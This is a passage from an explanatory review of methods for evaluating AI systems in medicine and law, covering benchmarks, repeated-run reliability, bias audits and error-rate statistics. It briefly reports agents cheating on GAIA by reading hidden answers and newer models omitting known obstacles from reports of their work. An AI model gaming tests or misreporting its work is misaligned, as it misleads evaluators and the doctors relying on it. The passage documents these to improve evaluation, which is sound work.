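An unweighted count would show little of the difference, because the model found four of seven actions in the first row and three of seven in the second.

Wu and colleagues chose the weights by searching a grid of possible values for a region where the ranking of models stayed stable, not by judging that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. This makes F1 a reasonable way to rank systems, but a hospital that wants to know how much harm to expect would have to choose its own weights.

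### Scores of 2026 systems

The four clinical products had the lowest rates of severe error, and Wu and colleagues detected no statistically significant differences among them. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) nevertheless ranks the company's own product, LiSA, first, with an F1 of 86.15% and potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases. Fortune (2026) reported that Doximity's Ask ranked first and that the test also included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

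Fortune also described the benchmark as 1,100 real cases. In fact it has 100 cases and 1,000 variants, in which doctors approved changes that should not affect the advice. As in the ChatGPT Health study, variants add less information than new cases would. If each case has m versions and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n answers are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Wu and colleagues report correlations between 0.5 and 0.85. With 11 versions of each case, the 1,100 answers are worth somewhere between 116 and 183 independent answers. A severe-error rate of 2.9% then amounts to only three to five independent failures, which is too few to separate the leading products.

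Whether clinical products beat general-purpose models depends on the test. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that researchers at NYU Langone Health had reached the opposite result a month earlier. In their tests, general-purpose models did better than products including OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on three sets of clinical questions.

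The clinical products as a group outscored the four best general models under every prompt, so the form of the request doesn't explain the NOHARM result. Asking explicitly for a complete answer raised the general models' scores and lowered those of the clinical products, probably because the companies had already tuned their own instructions.

Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private so they can detect models that have learned the answers. To test this method, they gave one model the published answers and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the study showed this pattern.

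### Why omissions dominate

The share of errors that are omissions depends partly on how many opportunities a test offers for each kind of error. In the first version of NOHARM, 77% of severe errors were omissions, but chance alone would have produced 64%. The models leaned towards omission, but by much less than the raw percentage suggests.

The list of actions also makes omissions easier to detect than harmful recommendations. It includes every necessary action that the eight models and the doctors thought of, so a grader can always see when one of these is missing. A harmful recommendation counts only if it matches something on the list. If a newer model proposed a dangerous treatment that none of the eight older models had suggested, its score would not fall. Doctors could estimate how often this happens by reading a sample of the recommendations that matched nothing on the list.

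Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question. But excluding whole categories of action, such as counselling or referrals, made little difference to the ranking of the models. The severe omissions are harder to dismiss because three doctors independently judged that leaving the action out could seriously harm the patient. Such errors are hard for a reader to catch because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one.

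All of these rates describe harm that doctors expected, not harm observed in patients, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of real clinical events. Advice that omits a needed test harms a patient only if the patient has the disease, the doctor relies on the advice and no colleague orders the test. The raters also came mostly from academic medical centres, where practice may differ from that in a rural clinic. *No-Harm-Jury* cites another physician-led evaluation, which found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. That range cannot be compared directly with NOHARM's because the questions, the people asking and the definition of harm differed.

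### When the model has to ask

A NOHARM case gives the model all the information up front, and the model answers once. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify what information to request. A specialist wrote 20 difficult cases of blood cancer, and seven other specialists reviewed them. Each case ran in three rounds, from the first visit to the choice of long-term treatment. The model could request one piece of information at a time, such as a blood count or a genetic test, and chose when to give a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

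The best of 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. Models gathered about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results that determine treatment became available. Models that gathered more information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69.

Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would also appear if better models were better at both. Giving the same models the complete file and scoring them again would help show which explanation is right.

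The team also classified errors in the written reasoning of 17 models, using categories that psychologists apply to doctors:

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Holding on to a first impression despite contrary evidence |
| Confirmation bias | Attending only to evidence that supports the favoured diagnosis |
| Premature closure | Accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly |
| Availability bias | Favouring a diagnosis that comes easily to mind |
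| Search satisficing | Ending the search after one plausible explanation |
| Hallucinated information | Using findings that are not in the case |
| Logical contradiction | Making claims that cannot all be true |
| Over-differentiating | Listing too many possible diagnoses without ranking them |

Braitsch and colleagues classify the first five as cognitive biases and the last three as process errors. The most common errors were search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring, while invented findings were rare. Ten of the 93 errors were of high severity and none was critical. They state that process errors outnumbered biases. This is hard to reconcile with their definitions, since the three most common errors are all biases.

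Only 8.8% of the 1,008 pieces of reasoning contained any of these errors, although the models lost almost half of the available marks. One reason is that the taxonomy deliberately excludes incomplete investigations, missed findings and wrong diagnoses, which the benchmark scores elsewhere. Another is that the grader judged the reasoning against the information the model had at the time. A model that never requested a genetic test can reason correctly from the information it has and still choose the wrong treatment. A hospital that checked only whether a model's explanation sounded sensible would therefore miss most of its failures. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the labels and people checked only a sample of 50, so the 8.8% is not an expert estimate.

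### A stroke test with 2025 and 2026 models

In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues, 2026), a neurosurgeon played the patient in ten invented cases of stroke and related conditions, and did all the grading. Each model could ask up to 20 questions, and then proposed tests and treatments one at a time. Half the marks were for taking the history and half for the proposed tests and treatments. A critical mistake, meaning one that could directly cause the patient's death, reduced the score for that half of the case to zero. The team set in advance a safety threshold of 80% overall with no critical mistakes.

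Nine models tested in October 2025 averaged 48.7% and made 14 critical mistakes. Nine newer ones tested in June 2026 averaged 69.5% and made three. The two sets came from partly different developers, but models from the same developer improved as well:

| Developer | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 60.5% | GPT-5.5: 75.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 58.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 63.7% |
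| DeepSeek | V3.1: 48.3% | V4-Pro: 64.3% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2: 32.2% | Kimi K2.6: 52.0% |

Only Claude Fable 5 (87.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (80.3%) passed the threshold. Passing is weak evidence of safety because each model ran only once, and a model that made a critical mistake in one case out of four would still have about a 6% chance of making none in ten cases. The neurosurgeon also knew which model he was marking, and no second grader checked the marks.

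Nine of the 17 critical mistakes occurred in one case, a stroke that needed a clot-dissolving drug quickly. Four models did not check laboratory results first, one did not check blood sugar, and four proposed the dose used in Western countries instead of the Japanese dose. An American grader might well have accepted the Western dose. Graders therefore have to judge medical advice by the standards of the country where people will use it.

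These mistakes leaned less strongly towards omission than those in NOHARM. Two of the 17 were plain omissions, in which a model never examined the arteries of the neck. Seven were wrong treatments or wrong doses. In the other eight, the model proposed a treatment before a necessary check or a more urgent step, and a grader could call that either an omission or a commission. The scoring explains part of the difference, because Masuda and colleagues reserved the heaviest penalty for a short list of dangerous errors and made smaller deductions for most missing items.

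### Invented and misused authorities in legal research

Lawyers worry most about a different error, in which a model cites a case that does not exist or does not support the claim. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the leading study of AI legal research tools, measured this error by putting just over 200 questions to three commercial products and GPT-4 in 2024. Some were ordinary research questions, while others concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, asked for simple facts, or contained a false premise.

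The researchers graded each answer on whether it was correct and whether the authorities it cited supported it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support. They counted a response as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no valid authority for a correct statement.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
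| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | over 60% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI would rank equally on hallucination rate alone, but Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers about three times as often. Unlike Ask Practical Law AI, GPT-4 rarely withheld an answer, so it was wrong far more often.

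The commercial tools search a database of real legal documents before they answer, which makes them less likely to invent a case, but they may still describe a real case wrongly or rely on one that a higher court has since overruled. A lawyer who checks only that the case exists will miss these errors. The researchers chose many of the questions to expose such weaknesses, so the rates do not apply to ordinary research, and they describe products from 2024. Fabricated citations in court filings cannot be used to calculate the rate for ordinary research either, because nobody counts the filings in which the citations were sound.

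Much of the apparent contrast between models' errors of omission in medicine and errors of commission in law comes from what the graders counted. The legal study had no list of the authorities that a competent researcher should find, so an answer that cited three sound cases but missed a fourth that helped the other side could still count as accurate. NOHARM has such a list for medical actions, but Wu and colleagues did not assess the citations that clinical products attach to their advice, so an invented journal article would not have lowered a product's score. A direct comparison would need both checks in both fields.

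## Repeated runs, altered inputs and changed conditions

A grader who marks one answer learns how the model handled one wording of a question on one occasion. Another patient may describe the same symptoms differently, or the database behind a legal research tool may be down. Evaluators can study the effects of such differences by keeping the task the same and changing one thing at a time.

| What the evaluator changes | What a different result exposes |
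|---|---|
| Nothing: the same input runs again | Inconsistency, where success depends partly on luck |
| The wording, with the same meaning | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| An irrelevant detail, such as a patient's name | Bias or distraction |
| A tool or data source, which fails or changes format | Brittleness, for example reporting a database error as "no results" |
| The model version | Regression, where the new version fails at something the old one could do |

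These tests can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model is given the same case twice and sends the patient to hospital once but advises staying at home the other time, at least one answer is wrong. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the model is right, because it can make the same error every time, as Gemini did on many of the eye charts.

### Running the same task again

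Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, meaning they could use tools and take several steps on their own. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web and reading files. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

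Their protocol runs each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)².

- If half of the runs succeed, p = 0.5 and the score is (1 − 1)² = 0.
- If nine in ten succeed, p = 0.9 and the score is (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.
- If all succeed or all fail, the score is 1.

The agent's consistency score is the average over all tasks. Agents with the same accuracy can have very different scores. Suppose one agent always succeeds on six of ten tasks and always fails on the other four, while another has a 60% chance of success on every task. Both are 60% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. The first agent's owner can find the four tasks it fails and give them to a person, which the second agent's owner cannot do because that agent is equally likely to fail on any task.

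Two runs of the same task have the same outcome with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + consistency) / 2. At a consistency of 0.64, two runs have the same outcome 82% of the time.

Running each task five times makes an agent look somewhat more consistent than it is. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so the average score is 0.2. The first version of the study had a worse problem, which made agents look less consistent than they were. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, the original formula gave a task a score of zero unless its runs all succeeded or all failed. The team corrected the formula after four readers noticed the mistake.

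The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did not offer this setting and ran with their defaults. Even at temperature zero, outcomes varied, because small rounding differences on busy servers can change a word and everything after it. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model set to zero will give the same answer every time.

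### Rewording the request and breaking the tools

Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by comparing accuracy before and after a change:

robustness = accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, robustness is 0.9. They calculated this ratio for three kinds of change:

- Prompt robustness: GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction.
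- Fault robustness: tools failed with a probability of 0.2, for example by timing out or rejecting the agent's login.
- Environment robustness: the tools returned the same information in another form, with renamed fields or a different date format.

The ratio compares two averages, so it can hide many changes in individual outcomes that cancel out. If an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and rewording makes it fail ten of those but succeed on ten others, its robustness is a perfect 1 even though a fifth of the outcomes changed. Anyone testing a high-stakes use should also count how many tasks changed in each direction.

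A robust agent does not need to finish every task after a fault. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success if a system detects that its evidence is incomplete and stops or asks a person. For example, a legal research tool that cannot reach its database should report the failure to the lawyer. If it instead reports that no relevant precedent exists, the network fault has caused an error of omission.

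### Reliability improved less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Four of the 15 agents on the tracker, which averages the two sets of tasks, show how loosely the measures are related:

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
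| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The least accurate agent was almost as consistent as the most accurate one because it failed most tasks on every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways to approach a task.

Agents coped well with faults and changed formats, but rewording the prompt affected some models much more than others. On GAIA alone, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark*. Rewording had less effect on most leading models on τ-bench, where a reworded request still leads to one of a few permitted actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run an entirely different web search.

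OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 60.3% accurate in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and GPT-5.5 was 79.5% accurate in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83, while prompt robustness improved more, from 0.87 to 1.00. There were only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

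Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability follows from the formula for outcome consistency. Raising the chance of success on every task from 10% to 90% would make an agent far more useful but leave its outcome consistency at exactly 0.64. The overall reliability score also includes how well the agent's stated confidence matched its success, and whether it took similar steps and used similar resources each time, although reaching the right refund by a different route is not an error. The finding therefore means that owners are not much better at predicting where the newer agents will fail, even if those agents fail less often than the old ones.

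Rabanser and colleagues designed the score to separate how often an agent fails from how predictably it fails. Their post *New Paper* answers the objection that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They put the level needed for autonomous work in high-stakes settings at 99.9% to 99.999% and doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. A buyer who wants one number for such a use would do better with the share of tasks on which every run succeeds, since consistent failure doesn't raise it.

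The team also found that some agents had been cheating. The answers to GAIA were in a folder the agents could open, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted the questions and answers. Finding the answers this way makes an agent look both accurate and consistent. The researchers blocked access to these sources before producing the final results.

### Humanity's First Exam

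Even the best models score lower on easy questions when every answer must be right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Most people can answer these questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, those five averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Weaker models' scores fell much further. One solved at least 98.5% of the families at some point in several tries but only 18.6% consistently.

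Some of this fall is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each answer would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The 85.8% therefore reflects much the same errors as the single-try score, and is no sign of a weakness in the best models that single tries had missed. It matters more to someone who needs a whole series of answers to be right.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had got it wrong in four tries, so the test is not a random sample of easy questions. This makes it good at detecting remaining weaknesses, but its failure rates will be higher than those for everyday questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

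Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. A model that reads a medical chart or an aerial photograph relies on abilities similar to those it uses to count mugs. Evaluators of such uses should repeat the reading step separately, because an expert who sees only the final advice may not notice that the model misread the picture.

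### Changing a name or a gender

A counterfactual test changes a detail that should make no difference and checks whether the answer changes. The ChatGPT Health study did this with the patient's race and sex. The paired cases need careful design. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models in emergency triage, swaps the patient's gender and first name in its main test and keeps the complaint, vital signs, history, medication and allergies the same. It leaves out 22 cases, such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, in which the swap would make no medical sense. One of its controls replaces a name with another from the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah".

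Tests that alter a patient's details need a harmless rewording as a control, because models also respond to changes that carry no information. In *Compared to What?* (2026), swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer in 14.9% of 919 medical exam cases, and harmless rewording changed it in 14.1%. The difference is less than one percentage point, or about seven cases, whereas the first figure alone would suggest that gender affected about one answer in seven.

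Equal rates of change do not rule out bias, however, because the changes can go in different directions. Suppose rewording 1,000 cases changes the model's urgency rating in 140 of them, raising it in 70 and lowering it in 70. Suppose describing the patients as women also changes 140 ratings, but raises 20 and lowers 120. Both tests have a 14% rate of change, but in the second, 100 more ratings are lowered than raised.

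*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) added one non-clinical phrase at a time to a case, for example about insurance or housing. It then recorded the size and direction of any change in urgency level from the same model's answer to the plain case. The audit turned off random sampling so that chance would not affect the comparison. A model might still change its answer because the case contains extra text, so adding a neutral phrase is a useful control. The prompt also told the models to consider only clinical severity and ignore race, language, insurance and similar attributes. A product without that instruction might react more strongly to the added phrases.

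A model could pass all of these stability tests by ignoring most of what it reads. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) therefore treats stability under irrelevant changes and correct responses to relevant ones as separate abilities. A triage evaluation needs both kinds of change. For example, if a laboratory result changes from normal to dangerous, the model's advice should change too.

### Distribution shift without known training data

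Distribution shift is hard to identify in a general-purpose model because doing so requires comparing the cases it is used on with those it was trained on. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text and images and seldom publish a full list of the contents, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a kind of case is new to the model. For example, a rare disease may appear in thousands of training documents, and a common complaint may appear mostly in textbook language that patients do not use.

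The other half of the comparison is missing too, because users can ask anything. An overall error rate is an average in which each kind of request counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

overall error rate = sum of (share of requests × error rate on those requests).

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed distribution of requests over which to calculate how often it fails. It may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions, which requires agreement on what counts as a failure. This is also often unclear for agents, because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route.

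Evaluators can avoid the question of what the model has seen by starting from the use:

1. Define the intended conditions: who will use the system, for what, with which inputs and tools.
2. Divide them into strata, for example by language, site, type of case and date.
3. Collect cases with a reference standard in each stratum.
4. Measure how far performance falls from one stratum to another.

Comparing results with and without a change measures its effect, even if nobody knows why the effect occurs. Cases should also be stratified by date, because a model may have memorised older cases along with their answers. If the model performs much worse on cases that postdate its training, the results on older cases probably overstate its ability.

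The comparison between hospitals for Epic's sepsis model followed this pattern, and some recent work applies similar designs to general-purpose models. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) gives altered triage cases to both doctors and five language models and reports accuracy separately by set of cases and by type of recommendation. With the patient's gender removed, the doctors averaged 83.5% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4o, 80.4% for Llama, 73.3% for Qwen, 67.7% for MedGemma and 55.4% for DeepSeek. The doctors' results help to explain why a model might do worse on altered cases than on unaltered ones. If the doctors' accuracy also fell, the altered cases may have become harder, but if only the model's fell, the problem is more likely to be in the model.

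Most tests don't break results down by language. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) added mistakes typical of non-native writers to English prompts and measured how much five open models relied on gender stereotypes. In one task, the model had to decide whether a pronoun referred to, for example, a farmer or a librarian. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was when the right answer fitted the stereotype.

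| Model | No mistakes | 10% of words | 20% of words | 30% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 16.0 | 18.5 | 20.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.0 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 6.7 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |

The largest Qwen model relied least on stereotypes in English without mistakes, but its gap nearly doubled at the highest level of mistakes. The increases were smaller when 10% to 20% of words contained mistakes, which is the typical range for real learners.

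Marcuzzi and colleagues also tested higher-stakes decisions, in which the model had to give a benefit or opportunity to one of two people. The failure direction was different here, with the models favouring women over men. Mistral chose the woman in about 69% of decisions with clean prompts and 72% with mistakes in 30% of the words. The pattern was less regular than in the pronoun task, and the largest Qwen model favoured women slightly less at the 30% level than with clean prompts. These models are fairly small, so the figures may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

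The number of strata, and with it the cost of testing, grows quickly. Five languages, four sites, six types of case and two periods make 240 combinations. Testing each factor separately needs far fewer cases but misses problems that arise only in combination, such as a model that handles Polish well and children well but not Polish messages about children. Small strata also produce imprecise estimates. If a model makes errors in 10% of 200 English cases and 16% of 200 Polish ones, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 13 percentage points, so it is unclear whether Polish speakers get worse advice. An evaluator with a limited budget should spend it on the combinations where an error would do the most harm.

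### When the model version changes

A new version of a model can be worse at something important even if it is better overall. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on two recent models. Both performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they were worse at resisting attempts to get around their safety rules, and it adjusted what they refuse.

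The first of these changes could do damage in a high-stakes task. If an agent searched three of four medical databases, failed to open the last and did not mention the failure, it would give a doctor false reassurance. A test that scored only the final answer could easily miss the change. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that a more accurate model may be no more consistent, robust or well calibrated than its predecessor, and may be less so.

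An evaluator comparing two versions of an AI system should run both on the same cases and count the errors the new version corrects and the new ones it makes, because overall accuracy only reflects the difference between these counts. Suppose that on 500 triage cases a new version corrects 40 old errors and makes 20 new ones. Accuracy rises by four percentage points, but if 15 of the new errors are missed emergencies, a hospital may still prefer the old version.

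Some of those 60 changes would have happened without any update. If outcome consistency is 0.8 for every case, two runs of the same version have different outcomes in (1 − 0.8) / 2 = 10% of cases, which is 50 of the 500. To separate a real regression from chance, the evaluator has to run both versions several times and look for cases whose success rate has clearly fallen, for example from five out of five to none out of five. The differences between runs of the old version serve as a baseline, as the differences caused by harmless rewording do in a test for bias.

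The rule from Pan and colleagues, to retest whatever a change affects, also applies to the collection of documents that a system searches. How much work it requires depends on what changed:

- A new model can affect everything, so every stratum needs new runs.
- A new prompt or answer format can change the advice itself, as it did in triage, so the evaluator should repeat the main tests and check the failure direction.
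- An updated document collection calls for new questions about the changed documents, plus old questions whose answers should have stayed the same.
- A new tool or data format calls for another round of fault and format tests.

Some systems now learn from their own experience and keep the changes. Pan and colleagues would treat each such change as a new version, which the owner then has to test and monitor. This could make testing almost continuous, so an owner who cannot test that often would have to turn off the learning or limit when it happens.

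### Do artificial alterations resemble real changes?

A paraphrase by GPT-4o is likely to be fluent and complete, but a frightened patient may leave out the main symptom, mention it last or use the wrong word for it. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their alterations cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice. They left out, for example, major changes to a database's structure and new versions of the tools' interfaces. The near-perfect scores for fault robustness may therefore be due as much to easy faults as to the agents' robustness.

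Marcuzzi and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the types of mistake and their relative frequencies from collections of real learners' writing, but their four types account for only 37% to 43% of the corrections in those collections. Real non-native writers also choose different words, and may describe pain or family relationships in ways that a rule for misplacing prepositions would not produce.

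In real use, several features also change at once. A clinic that serves patients in another language may have older patients, different diseases and fewer laboratory tests. Altering one feature at a time could underestimate the combined effect, or overestimate it if the evaluator chooses alterations much stranger than anything users write.

Artificial alterations make it easier than real data does to identify why a model's performance changes. If an evaluator runs the same case with and without an alteration and allows for chance, any remaining difference must come from the alteration. When a model does worse on real messages from another country, the cause could be the language, the patients or the reference standard. A clear drop in performance under a realistic alteration is therefore good evidence of a weakness, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that the model will cope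 with real conditions.

The two methods work best together. Before introducing a model in a new setting, a hospital could collect a few hundred real messages from that setting and have doctors establish the right answers. It could then compare the model's fall in accuracy on those messages with the fall caused by its artificial alterations. If accuracy falls much further on the real messages, the alterations have missed something, and the doctors can read the failed cases to find out what.

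## From test results to an error rate in use

The error rate that doctors find on a few hundred real messages is only an estimate of the rate on future messages. The estimate may be misleading because the sample contains too many difficult cases, many answers concern the same few patients, the grader makes mistakes, or the worst failures are too rare to appear in any test a hospital could afford. Statisticians have methods for all of these problems, and most of the methods predate language models.

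### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

Evaluators usually report a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, as a single percentage. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that this percentage might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is the model's accuracy on exactly those questions. Generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy on the wider population of similar questions from which the benchmark is a sample. A hospital needs something closer to generalized accuracy, because its patients' questions will differ from the benchmark's.

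Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Suppose a test has n questions and the model answers each one k times. Write W for the variance within questions, which comes from the model answering the same question correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. Write B for the variance between questions, which comes from the model having a better chance on some questions than on others. The variance of the measured accuracy is then

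- W / (nk) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy
- B / n + W / (nk) as an estimate of generalized accuracy.

Two invented models show the difference. Both are 80% accurate on 100 questions. The steady model is always right on 80 questions and always wrong on the other 20, so all its variance is between questions. The erratic model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, so all its variance is within questions. The table gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

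| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | 0 | ±7.8 |
| Benchmark accuracy, 5 runs | 0 | ±3.5 |
| Generalized accuracy, 1 run | ±7.8 | ±7.8 |
| Generalized accuracy, 5 runs | ±7.8 | ±3.5 |

Repeated runs give the evaluator no more information about the steady model, so only new questions will narrow its margin. The usual shortcut, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n, gives ±7.8 points for both models. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, accepts this shortcut for generalized accuracy but warns that it makes the margin for benchmark accuracy too wide. It also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor could then truthfully advertise a better test result that is little evidence of better performance on new questions.

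### Separating questions from runs

Evaluators rarely know B and W in advance. Keller and colleagues estimate them with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard technique in other fields that few AI evaluators use. A simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u,

where p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability and u is the easiness of the question. The method treats u as a random draw from a bell curve, and the width of the curve shows how much questions differ. If a is 1.4, the model has an 80% chance on an average question, a 60% chance on a question one unit harder, and a 92% chance on a question one unit easier.

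Keller and colleagues applied the technique to 22 leading models on three benchmarks. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. Compared with the logic task, the models' results on the table task varied less across repeated runs of the same question but more from one question to another. The two averages don't show this difference. An evaluator who can fund more testing should therefore put more of it into new questions for the table task and into repeated runs for the logic task.

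Difficulty estimates can also expose faults in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty.

Mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods, but they require more assumptions, such as a bell-curve distribution. Defence testers also rely on mixed models. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that these models can account for good and bad days during a trial, so that the results apply beyond the days tested.

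Readers can still draw too strong a conclusion from a mixed model. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used one to compare several AI models' answers to yes-or-no questions about 200 papers, with a random effect for each paper. It found no strong evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 or three other models differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But a test can miss a real difference. The analysis also compared how often the models gave a particular answer, so two models could match overall and still disagree about many individual papers.

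Generalized accuracy covers a wider population of questions, but only questions like those in the benchmark, so it is not yet an error rate in use. If the benchmark consists of exam questions, no statistical model can make its results represent messages from frightened patients. If the hospital's test set is a random sample of its own messages, the test population matches the population in use, at least until the patients or the messages change.

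### What a variant of a case is worth

NOHARM's 1,100 answers were worth fewer than 200 independent ones, and the formula behind that figure follows from the same split between cases and runs. Let σ² be the variance of a single answer and ρ the correlation between two answers to variants of the same case. If a case has m variants, the sum of its answers has a variance of

mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the answers were independent, it would be mσ². The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and that formula divides the number of answers by it.

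With 16 variants per case and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5. The 64 responses behind ChatGPT Health's 52% under-triage rate would then count as about 7.5 independent ones. The margin of error would be roughly ±36 percentage points instead of ±12, and even that understates the uncertainty, because the usual formula works poorly with so few cases.

Adding more variants soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.5, one case is worth this many independent answers:

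| Variants | Independent answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 1.98 |

However many variants are used, each case is worth at most 1/ρ independent answers, so four cases are worth at most eight. If ρ were 0.85, the top of the range that Wu and colleagues measured for NOHARM, four cases would be worth fewer than five.

Variants of a case are much better for measuring the effect of a change than for estimating an error rate. If two variants differ only in whether a relative plays down the symptoms, the difficulty of the case affects both and largely cancels out when they are compared. The variance of the difference between them is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a higher correlation ρ makes the estimated effect more precise. A design with 16 variants of each case can therefore reliably show whether the relative's reassurance changes the advice but still give a poor estimate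 of how often the advice is wrong.

The best number of variants also depends on what they cost. For a fixed budget, the most precise overall rate comes from

m = √((cost of a new case / cost of another variant) × (1 − ρ) / ρ).

If writing a case and agreeing on its answer costs 100 times as much as running and grading one more variant, a correlation of 0.5 gives ten variants per case. If the two cost the same, it gives one variant per case.

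### Samples that contain too many risky cases

Evaluators often oversample risky cases because a random sample may contain too few errors to study. They must then correct for this before reporting an overall error rate. To do so, they divide the cases into strata, sample each one separately, and weight each stratum's error rate by its share of all cases.

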